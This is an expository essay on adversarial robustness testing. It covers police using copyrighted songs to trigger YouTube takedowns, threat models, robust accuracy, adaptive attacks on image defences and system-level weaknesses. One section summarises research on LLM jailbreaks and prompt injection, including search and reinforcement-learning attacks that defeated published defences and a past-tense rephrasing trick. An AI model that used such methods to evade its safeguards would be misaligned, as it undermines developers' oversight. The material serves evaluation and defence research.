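# Attacks on machine learning systems that aim at more than misclassification, and what they mean for testing robustness

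## What a robustness test measures and what surrounds a deployed model

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone is trying to make it fail. The field grew up largely around image recognition. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace much of the interest to a finding by Szegedy and colleagues. They could take a photograph that a leading model labelled correctly and make the model give a different label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers now commonly rate a model by searching for such changes and counting how often the changes fool it. But people who attack a real product may have other goals, such as getting a stranger's post removed or running up a company's computing bill, and the models they exploit sometimes make no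 mistakes.

### Pop songs against video recordings

In the summer of 2021, activists stood on the steps of a courthouse in Oakland, California, listening to the pre-trial hearing of a police officer charged with manslaughter. When sheriff's deputies told them to move their banners, the activists began to film. Gizmodo's *Watch a Police Officer Admit He's Playing a Taylor Swift Song* recounts that one deputy took out a phone, turned up Taylor Swift's "Blank Space" and slid the phone into his shirt. He told the activists they could record all they liked, and added, "I just know it can't be posted to YouTube," according to a transcription by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

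The deputy was counting on Content ID, YouTube's copyright filter. Record labels and other large rights holders send YouTube their recordings, and Content ID compares the digital fingerprint of each upload with that collection. Lamstein (2024) points out in *Swifties or Swift Suppression?* that the filter cannot tell background music from piracy, so a snippet from a phone speaker matches just as a pirated music video does. When Content ID finds a match, YouTube follows a rule that the rights holder chose in advance. It can block the video, run advertisements that earn money for the rights holder, or only share the viewing figures. In the deputy's plan, the song really is in the recording, so the match is correct, and the harm comes from the rule that blocks the video.

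Other officers had the same idea. That February, police in Beverly Hills played Sublime's "Santeria" and the Beatles' "Yesterday" while an activist filmed them for Instagram, and in September an Illinois officer's incident report mentioned recent advice to play music when citizens film them, according to Reason.

The best-known attempts failed. Engadget's *Cop tried to use a Taylor Swift song to keep protestor video* reports that the Oakland video got almost 800,000 views on Twitter and another 300,000 on YouTube, the site the deputy had named. The Beverly Hills recording with the Sublime song stayed up on Instagram. The likely reason is that most music owners would rather earn money from a video than block it. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, "monetize" is the rule that rights holders most often apply to music. Plagiarism Today's *Can You Weaponize Copyright to Prevent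 Livestreaming?* also stresses that a match can lead to anything from tracking to a takedown. The sheriff's office had no rule against the tactic at first but later wrote one.

Well-known failures are a poor sample, though, because a video that a filter stops at upload gives journalists nothing to report. EFF also argues that once a case reaches the press, neither the platform nor the label will take the video down. The mechanism can work. Berkman Klein Center's *Prediction from Lumen Database researchers cited by Vice* (2021) notes that platforms had repeatedly removed videos of Black Lives Matter protests because of music in them, apparently without anyone having planned it. A technically minded officer could also learn from creators' public complaints which songs lead to removal, as EFF observed after the Beverly Hills case, and choose the music accordingly.

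YouTube has since changed its rules. It now treats square or vertical videos of up to three minutes as Shorts, its short-video format, if they were uploaded on or after 15 October 2024. Its policy is to block worldwide any Short longer than one minute while a copyright claim is active, whatever the rights holder prefers. According to York University, the Oakland video ran for 2 minutes 55 seconds, with the song starting at 31 seconds. If an activist filmed the same scene today with the phone held upright, and Content ID caught the song, the trick would work, at least at first.

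Repairing the video has since become easier. In July 2024 YouTube updated a tool that removes the claimed song and keeps the other sound, although TechSpot quotes the company's warning that this may fail when a song is hard to remove. Since May 2026 uploaders can also replace the song with an AI-generated instrumental, as Complete Music Update's *YouTube to let video creators swap out Content ID tracks* (2026) reported. In 2019 YouTube forbade rights holders to make money from very short or unintentional uses of a song, but only when they claimed the video by hand. The rule did not cover automatic matches, which YouTube described as the vast majority of claims.

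### Classifiers and their errors

Content ID checks whether two recordings match. Many other filters are classifiers, models that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". Engineers train a classifier on examples whose labels they know, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the model) to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. The trained classifier usually produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. The model misclassifies an input when it assigns the wrong label.

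An image-sharing site that bans graphic violence might run a violence detector over every upload. The detector can flag a harmless picture (a false positive) or miss a violent one (a false negative), and raising its threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. If 1,000 of a million daily uploads are violent, and the detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, it misses 50 violent pictures and flags 9,990 harmless ones along with 950 violent ones. More than nine in ten flagged pictures are therefore harmless. How much this matters to the people who posted them depends on what the site does with flagged pictures, which the detector's accuracy doesn't measure.

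An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Gilmer and colleagues deliberately choose this broad definition because it depends on who made the input and why, and doesn't require the input to resemble any other. Much of the research considers a narrower case, bounded perturbations, which are changes of no more than a fixed amount to an input that the model handles correctly.

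### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

Testing a defence requires a threat model, which states what the defence is meant to withstand. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue for stating one partly on scientific grounds, because if a proposal doesn't name the attacks it should withstand, either no experiment can contradict it or almost any experiment can.

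This literature usually defines an attacker's goal as a kind of misclassification. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, while in a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular one, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Sometimes only one direction of error counts. In malware detection, for example, Carlini and colleagues note that defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign and find the reverse error "uninteresting". That choice is sensible for many antivirus products but would be a poor one for a filter whose false positives benefit someone.

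A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. The details of black-box access matter a good deal, such as whether the number of queries is limited and whether the replies contain the model's probabilities or just the winning label. Carlini and colleagues advise testing against the white-box attacker, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security engineering that a defence should hold up even when the attacker knows how it works. A model that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box one, but the converse does not hold.

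Capabilities are the changes the attacker can make. For images, researchers mostly allow any altered input $x'$ whose distance from the original $x$ is at most some small number $\epsilon$. For example, under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a popular choice, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_0$ "norm", at most $\epsilon$ pixels may change, each by any amount. Researchers assume that a small enough change leaves the true label the same, as when a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so they count a new answer from the model as a mistake.

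### The usual test, with numbers

Gilmer and colleagues write the standard test in two steps. The first looks for the worst perturbation of a single input:

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the change and $L$ the loss. Of all changes smaller than $\epsilon$, the attacker takes the one that pushes the loss highest. (Many papers, and the example below, also allow a change of exactly $\epsilon$.) The second step counts the errors. Gilmer and colleagues write it as an average over the whole distribution of data; for a test set of $n$ inputs it becomes:

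$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,f(x_i+\delta_i) \neq y_i\,]$$

The function $f$ gives the model's answer, and $\delta_i$ is the worst change that the first step found for the $i$-th input, $x_i$, whose correct label is $y_i$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The result is the share of test inputs that the attacker can turn into errors. Gilmer and colleagues note that papers often call this share "adversarial robustness", which is somewhat confusing because a high value is bad. Robust accuracy, the figure most people quote, is one minus this share.

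In a toy version of the violence detector, each picture has two pixels, with brightness $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. The detector computes the score $2a - b - 0.5$ and labels the picture violent if the score is above zero. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. To hide a violent picture, the attacker's best move is to darken the first pixel by 0.1 and brighten the second by 0.1, which lowers the score by $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$. To make a harmless picture look violent, the attacker does the opposite and raises the score by 0.3.

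| Picture | Correct label | $a$ | $b$ | Score | Score after the worst change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | violent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | correct |
| B | violent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | false negative |
| C | harmless | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | correct |
| D | harmless | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | false positive |
| E | harmless | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | false positive |

Without an attacker, the detector gets four of the five pictures right, so its accuracy is 80%. It gets E wrong with or without an attack. Under attack it gets only two right, so its robust accuracy is 40%. The second formula gives 0.6 because three of the five pictures are misclassified under attack. The detector misses one violent picture and flags two innocent ones, and the formula gives each error the same weight.

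In the toy case, a line of algebra finds the worst change. For a neural network with millions of parameters, the exact search is generally intractable, so testers use approximate methods, typically following the gradient of the loss uphill in small steps. A weak search misses errors and makes the model look more robust than it is. Reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a stronger attack can only lower. This has happened often. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors had reported. They also suggest checking whether a model seems to hold up better against a white-box attacker than against a black-box one. If it does, the test is flawed, because the white-box attacker could ignore the extra knowledge and do at least as well.

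Even with a perfect search, a robustness test only estimates the probability that an input drawn from the data lies within $\epsilon$ of an error. It does not guarantee that any particular input is safe.

### The system around the model

All of this concerns the function $f$. A company that deploys a model puts other machinery around it, and the whole is an ML system. On the imaginary image-sharing site a picture might travel like this:

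upload → input processing → router → models → output filter → system policy → human review

Input processing shrinks each picture to the size that the models accept. The router sends every picture to a fast violence detector and sends the doubtful cases to a slower one that uses more compute. Another model writes captions for blind users, and an output filter deletes any telephone number from a caption before it appears. The system policy is the rule that turns a model's output into a consequence. This site deletes any picture with a violence score above 0.9 and suspends any account that collects three deletions in a month. Finally, a few employees hear appeals. Real products arrange these parts differently and often leave some out.

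According to YouTube's documentation, a rights holder's "match policy" determines what happens after Content ID finds a match. The rights holder can choose to block, monetize or track the video. The policy can also specify whether the sound, the picture or both must match and how long the match must be, and it can send claimed videos to a person for review. Two rights holders can therefore get identical matches and treat the uploader differently, even though a test of the matching software would give the same result for both.

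People can review YouTube's copyright claims, but few cases reach them. The company processed over 2.2 billion Content ID claims in 2024, of which rights holders made only about 6.9 million by hand, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The total rose to 2.5 billion in 2025 (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the 2024 claims and won more than 65% of those disputes, typically because the claimant dropped the claim or failed to answer. This success rate suggests that a fair number of bad claims stand because nobody contests them, but it can't be applied to all claims, since uploaders with a good case are presumably more likely to dispute.

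An outside audit also points to the surrounding rules. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode. Content ID wrongly flagged videos at a rate of 45% and missed videos it should have flagged at the same rate. Despite these error rates, the researchers judged the matching technology advanced and attributed the imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID, with "copyright trolls" driving the excess claims.

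### Three ways a goal can relate to a model error

Suppose that three people have designs on the image-sharing site.

Suppose a user wants to post a violent picture and edits it until the detector classifies it as harmless. Security researchers call this evasion. The user needs only this false negative, because it gets the picture posted. Robust accuracy is directly relevant to this attack, at least if the edits stay small.

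A photographer who wants a competitor off the site alters some pleasant landscapes so that the detector will score them as violent, then gives them away. The competitor posts three of them, and the site deletes all three and suspends the competitor under its suspension rule. The attacker needs the false positives only because they lead to the suspension. If an employee reviewed flagged pictures before the site deleted them, the detector would make the same errors, but the competitor would probably keep the account. Making the detector more robust would also help, but a test of the model covers only this second defense.

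An official who dislikes publicity at rallies could use the deputy's method with an image instead of a song, by standing in front of a large poster of a gory photograph. Every picture of the official then contains graphic violence, so the detector correctly flags the pictures and the site deletes them. The detector has made no error, and one with 100% robust accuracy would serve the official better than a less accurate one.

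Whether an attack relies on a model's error can depend on what the model is supposed to do. Content ID only checks whether sound or images match, and it did this correctly for the Oakland recording. Lamstein argues that bystanders' recordings of the police make a strong case for fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without a licence. If Content ID were supposed to decide whether a video breaks the law, flagging the recording would probably count as a false positive, and the deputy would have been exploiting an error. More accurate matching would not determine whether a use is fair. It makes more sense to judge a model by the label it was built to produce, and to look for the remaining problems in the rules for acting on that label.

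Gilmer and colleagues remark that if an attacker could reach their goal more easily without causing a labelling error, that would be a sign that the standard test misses something about a system's security. The attacks surveyed below are like the photographer's and the official's, in which a model's error is only a means to the attacker's goal or plays no part.

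## The case for testing the model by itself

Most researchers who test models against bounded perturbations know that real attackers have more freedom. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited" in a guide that explains how to test under it. They still defend it because its precision lets researchers do careful work, and because a model that fails under small perturbations will "almost certainly" also fail under more realistic attacks.

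### Claims that an experiment can contradict

Suppose the inventors of a defence claim that their model stays accurate when an attacker changes an image by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 1.5 (the ordinary straight-line distance, with each pixel value as a coordinate). A critic who fools the model with a change within that limit has refuted the claim. Under the rules that Carlini and colleagues propose, a critic who uses another kind of change may discover something important about the model's limits but hasn't broken the defence, because its inventors never claimed it would stop such changes.

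A shared limit also lets laboratories compare results and measure progress, which has been slow for a problem that looks easy. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a common rule lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports a robust accuracy of 47% for a model by Madry and colleagues, attacked under almost exactly this limit. In *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, the leading robust model reaches 75.28%, so after eight years an attacker can still get a wrong answer on about a quarter of the photographs. That model gets 93.6% of unaltered photographs right, 5.9 percentage points less than the best ordinary model.

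Carlini and colleagues also give two reasons for studying robustness that are unrelated to security. The first is that random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An adversarial search targets such failures directly, and if a powerful search finds none, the system probably won't fail by chance either. The second reason is scientific curiosity about how machines differ from people. Models classify natural images nearly as well as people do, but an attacker can often reduce their accuracy to the level of random guessing, far below that of the least informed person. For both purposes, it hardly matters whether a real attacker would use the perturbation.

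### Attacks made to fit the defence

A critic can refute a defence with one working attack, so a defender has to show that no attack works. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask inventors to attack their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Running well-known attacks at their default settings proves little, since other people tuned those attacks against older defences.

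Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose inventors all reported robustness against white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. Such a defence stops the usual attack by making the gradient useless, but the adversarial examples are still there.

Some defences, for instance, clean up each image with a function $g$ before the classifier $f$ sees it, and $g$ has no usable derivative. But a cleaned image looks much like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$. An attacker can run the cleaning step as normal and then, when computing the gradient, pretend that the step did nothing:

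$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Against defences that alter the image at random, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. They completely defeated six of the seven defences that depended on obfuscated gradients and partly defeated the other, within the limits each paper had set. The model by Madry and colleagues was one of the two that did not depend on obfuscated gradients. Madry and colleagues had used adversarial training, in which a program searches for the worst perturbations during training and the model learns to classify the perturbed images correctly. The same scrutiny gave researchers a reason to trust this model.

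The study also lists symptoms of a bad test. In most of them, a stronger attacker does worse than a weaker one. A search of many steps should beat a single step, and random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. Raising the limit on how much the attacker can change the input should produce more errors, until an attacker with no limit succeeds every time. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, spotted such a symptom in a published defence for recognising handwritten digits. The defence's inventors had let the attacker change each pixel by half of the full brightness range, which is enough to turn any digit into a plain grey square, yet their attacks hadn't reduced the accuracy to zero.

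By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. They published the results for all the defences they had initially selected, so selective reporting doesn't explain their success.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are largest, so the loss changes in jumps, and the gradient at one point can't be used to predict the loss a little further away. The inventors attacked it with 20 to 40 gradient steps and reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% for their best version, which also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging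 over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, so the defence had undone the benefit of the adversarial training it was meant to improve.

According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), the many broken defences have made reviewers so sceptical that a new defence must be almost perfect to get published, and this strictness discourages people from making modest improvements. Papers that propose attacks face more relaxed standards.

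### The same problem with language models

Large language models are harder to test in this way. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that their security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classifiers. Many tests concern jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to produce content that its developer forbids. Nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer, and the user can type anything, so there is no natural counterpart to $\epsilon$. Gradients are also much less helpful because text comes in discrete words.

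Testers often ask another language model to judge the answers. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when it is useless. A defence whose output filter resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score while missing every harmful answer the judge misses. When a company updates its model without notice, nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it.

Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating an attack on a loosely defined problem can be worthwhile when the harm is clear. But for scientific understanding, they want researchers to concentrate on formal sub-problems, as work on images did with bounded perturbations. They argue that if the field can't solve those, it is unlikely to solve the vaguer ones. They also report the opposing view that the problems have become harder because researchers have finally moved on from toy problems.

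Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, suggest sub-problems of this kind. A test could check only whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or developers could train a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. Testers would then know that a successful input exists, so if an attack missed it, the fault would lie with the attack. With ordinary language models, testers can't tell whether a failed attack means the model is robust, because automated attacks often fail even when the model has no defence. They also concede that narrow tests can miss simple tricks. For example, people discovered that rephrasing a forbidden request in the past tense got past most leading models, which automated attacks had not revealed.

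They also doubted that anyone would break language model defences in bulk, as had happened with image defences, because the work would take too many resources. Later that year, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team drawn largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bypassed twelve defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else.

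The team used four kinds of attack and picked the one most likely to work against each defence. The gradient method adapts the image attacks to text. In the search method, a language model repeatedly rewrites the more promising attempts. The reinforcement learning method also trains the attacking model on its own successes. For the fourth, the team held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The table gives some of the automated results.

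| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Search | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Search | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
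| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to detect planted instructions | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a dummy task and looks for repeated actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of the attacks on a fixed list of old ones, and the two prompting defences had let through as little as 1%. Testing with that list alone would have made all three defences look close to perfect.

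Readers can't use the rates to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its inventors had used. The rates don't show what an attack would cost a criminal either, because the team assumed ample computing power. It wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all. It also gave the search method each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a commercial product might well keep private. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

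On a selected subset of cases, the contestants collectively succeeded every time and the search method succeeded 69% of the time. A defence can therefore withstand a good automated attack and still be weak, which makes the procedure used for images difficult to copy. The result doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search method, because it compares a crowd with a single program.

Tramèr and colleagues had insisted that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by asking language models to break image defences unaided. The agent that did best on exercise-style defences broke 75% of them but only 13% of the defences from real research. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Language models have improved a great deal since March 2025, so current ones would probably do better. If such agents become reliable, thorough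 tests will take much less effort to run.

### From a model's score to a product's security

The argument that a model which fails the easy test will fail a harder one has a simple mathematical core. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the attacker may use in the easy test and $B$ the set in the harder one. If $B$ contains everything in $A$, then

$$\max_{x' \in A} L(x', y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B} L(x', y)$$

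An attacker with more options can still use the old ones, provided they want the same error and know at least as much about the model. A deployed product may not meet these conditions. On the imaginary image-sharing site, users can't see the violence detector's parameters, and the site shrinks each picture before the detector receives it, which might erase a delicate perturbation. The real attacker then has more freedom in some respects and less in others, so the inequality no longer applies. "Almost certainly" is a reasonable judgement from experience, given how often defences have failed.

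Herley (2016) also argues, in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, that a single successful attack can refute the claim that a measure is enough to make a system secure, but no observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary. A critic would have to produce a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can observe that a system will never be breached. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't prove that the password was safe or that the usual advice is wrong. Similarly, an experiment can refute the claim that a model withstands changes of up to 8/255, but not the claim that a secure product needs such a model, which depends on assumptions about what attackers will do.

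A low robust accuracy establishes that the model makes particular errors, since the tester has the inputs that cause them. Concluding that a product is in danger also requires assuming that attackers can find such inputs with their access, that the inputs still cause errors after preprocessing, and that no later filter or reviewer catches the result.

Testers can conclude even less from a high score. Some methods can prove that no perturbation within the limit will fool a model, but only for the images that testers check. The attacker's chance of success also depends heavily on whether they can choose the starting image. If the violence detector had a robust accuracy of 75% on violent pictures, a user who wants to post one specific picture would have a 25% chance of being able to disguise it. A user willing to post any of ten pictures would have a 94% chance of being able to disguise at least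 one, assuming that the pictures are independent ($1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$).

The limit on the perturbation needs a justification too. In the talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini urges researchers to attack real systems and says that such limits "don't matter" for malware, whose author only needs to keep the program working. Attacking ad blockers, by contrast, meets all of the talk's criteria for a worthwhile attack: new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model.

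Finally, robust accuracy matters to a product's security only if the attacker needs the model to make a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues assume this, but the official with the gory poster can succeed even when the model is correct.

The record of broken defences is strong evidence that researchers should test with precise threat models and adaptive attacks, but they can use both without making misclassification the goal. Nasr and colleagues ran several of their prompt injection tests in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for AI assistants that use tools. In AgentDojo, an attack succeeds when the assistant does what the attacker wanted, such as sending an unauthorised email. Testers can measure that directly, as Rando and colleagues point out.

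## The case for starting from what the attacker wants

Someone who attacks a product wants something from it and will send whatever inputs help them get it. In the standard test, researchers instead start by fixing what the attacker may do, usually with a limit $\epsilon$, and then look for someone who would want to do it. Critics say researchers have mostly failed to find such a person.

### How freely an attacker can choose the input

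Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by how freely they can choose the model's input. Some must start from a particular input, while others can make one from scratch. The finished input may also have to look a certain way or do a certain job. These constraints give five sets of rules for attackers.

| Rules | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can notice | None found |
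| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for genuine | A banned visitor walking past guards and a face recognition camera in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Anything with a required content or function | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
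| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Someone streaming a pirated boxing match has to get it past software that looks for copies of the official broadcast. The viewers want the stream to stay up, so they will put up with odd cropping, a wide border or footage of a television screen. A spammer can create an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure its distance from.

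Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to unnoticeable changes, and found none. Attackers may prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But if no subtle change works, they can make a cruder one or start from a different image. The standard test allows neither, so these attackers count as beaten. Well over fifty papers on defences used such rules, giving the attacker a random starting image and a small limit on how far it could be changed.

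The usual distances are also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most photographs it is a large change by these distances, because so many pixel values change.

A failed search in 2018 doesn't prove that no such product exists, and one good example would refute that claim. A plausible one later came from ad blocking, where a website that disguises its advertisements has to avoid spoiling the page for its visitors.

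### The knocked-over stop sign

Papers on small perturbations often give the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so slightly that people still read it correctly, but a self-driving car's camera system does not. One research team designed stickers that made image classifiers misread stop signs, although the stickers were easy to see.

Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Designing stickers that fool a model takes a lot of effort and expertise, and the stickers may not work on the model in a real car. An attacker who wants a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Neither requires any knowledge of machine learning, and both work in any light and from any angle.

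An attacker who knocks over a stop sign doesn't need a labelling error. A detector that then finds no upright sign at the junction is right, but the car may still drive through. A more robust detector wouldn't help. The car needs to be designed to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind.

Putting stickers on the sign can be a better attack than knocking it over. A fallen sign endangers human drivers too, so someone will probably report it and the authorities will put it back up. Stickers that affect only automated cars might stay in place for weeks, and an attacker who wanted to discredit one manufacturer might find them worth the effort. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can strengthen an attack on a sign. The better method depends on whether the attacker wants one crash or a long series of failures, and the standard threat model doesn't include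 that goal.

A model's error can also be worthless to an attacker when people check the output. Researchers have suggested that a motorist could avoid fines with a number plate that traffic cameras misread. But people can review the photographs, and a wrongly fined driver can go to court, so the misreading would mainly ensure that a person looks at the plate. The motorist would do better with a spray that overexposes the photograph, because a person couldn't read the plate either. A cheque that makes a cash machine read too large an amount will not fool the bank teller who later compares the image with the transaction.

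### A robust model and a different kind of change

People who advertise high robust accuracy as a security feature assume that a model that withstands small perturbations will also withstand other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues tested this assumption on a model that Madry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken this model within its limit, a change of up to 0.3 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

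Their attack freely changed the background of each picture but left the digit and a narrow margin around it untouched. People could still read the digits, but the model's robust accuracy under this attack was 0%. A second attack drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle. It used no information about the model's parameters or training data, and it needed a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

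Madry and colleagues never claimed that their model would withstand such changes, so their result still stands. But a site that used the model to block forbidden digits could not have relied on that result, because a user with a drawing program could have got past the filter in minutes.

An attacker can also send unaltered inputs and wait for the model to get one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". Many defences against small perturbations make this attack easier, because they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

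Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees about how much this matters. He argues that in security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He suggests choosing between models according to how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a robust model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

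### Weaknesses between the models

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft Research, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users when they wrote *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). Most critics have to guess how commercial products work. The lead author had also worked on the stop-sign stickers, so he knew the attacks that the team judged to be no significant concern for real deployments.

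The weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. On the imaginary image-sharing site, for example, one detector might recognise blood and another weapons, and the code might delete a picture only when both give a high score. A photograph of a wounded body with no weapon in view would then stay up, even though both detectors were right.

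Other problems arose when one model acted on the output of another. If the earlier model fails to reject an input the system should never process, the later one has to handle material unlike anything it was built for. According to Evtimov and colleagues, an attacker can use this to compromise the whole system. Even inputs that are merely strange can make the later components behave in undefined ways, which reveals information that helps an attacker search for better inputs.

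The attackers, who seem to have been the researchers themselves, seldom succeeded at their first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. A robustness test records only whether the search eventually finds an error, so it leaves out these failed attempts. In a product, failed attempts can reveal the attacker. Evtimov and colleagues therefore recommend that a system stop processing a user's inputs and stop revealing its answers after that user submits several suspicious inputs.

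This reasoning follows a principle from systems security called the work factor. Perfect security is usually impossible, so the defender tries to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. A good defence does this with little effort from the defender.

Suppose each attempt to disguise a violent picture has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. An attacker with unlimited attempts needs 20 on average. If the site suspends an account after three failures, the attacker has only a $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$ chance of succeeding with each account, and so needs about seven accounts on average. If every account requires its own phone number, the attack becomes much more of a nuisance, even though the detector and its robust accuracy haven't changed.

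The way a product takes in its inputs can also make an attacker's job harder. An attacker who can upload a file controls every pixel, but one who has to fool a camera needs a physical object or a projector. A system that also measures depth is even harder to fool. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that a physical adversarial example worked in only some frames of a video, so they suggest treating such inconsistency between frames as a sign of an attack.

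The team does not name the products, or report how many attacks it tried and how many failed, so nobody else can check what "seldom" meant. The work factor is also hard to estimate. A single overlooked flaw can make a difficult attack easy, and once someone publishes a working method, the next attacker can skip most of the work. The surrounding defences were not always strong either. Evtimov and colleagues found that the checks for invalid inputs were less robust than the models behind them.

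In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) drew a similar lesson from a red team exercise at Microsoft, in which employees attacked their own company's systems to find weaknesses. Access control and permissions, which long predate machine learning, were still the most important protection for systems that relied on it.

### Threat models for whole systems

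Researchers from universities and from companies such as Meta and Norton wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). To find out what security researchers were studying, they went through all 1,549 papers that four leading computer security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They picked out 131 candidates and, after reading these more closely, kept 88 that dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Two people read each paper independently and then compared their answers to twelve questions.

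Of the 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Companies also use simpler methods, such as decision trees, which have no gradient for an attacker to follow. About 63% of the papers experimented on images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, although the papers came from security conferences. About one in five built any part of a system beyond the model, and about one in five experimented on a real system.

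None of the real systems was "invisible", Apruzzese and colleagues' term for a system whose users can't tell whether, when or why it has reacted to them. A spammer whose post attracts no readers, for example, may not know whether a filter hid it or people just weren't interested. Such an attacker lacks the immediate feedback that most black-box attacks depend on.

The review probably understates the field's preference for isolated models, since it leaves out machine learning conferences, where authors presumably think less about products. It also ends before chatbots became popular. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper in the review is correct individually, but they object to what the papers leave out as a group.

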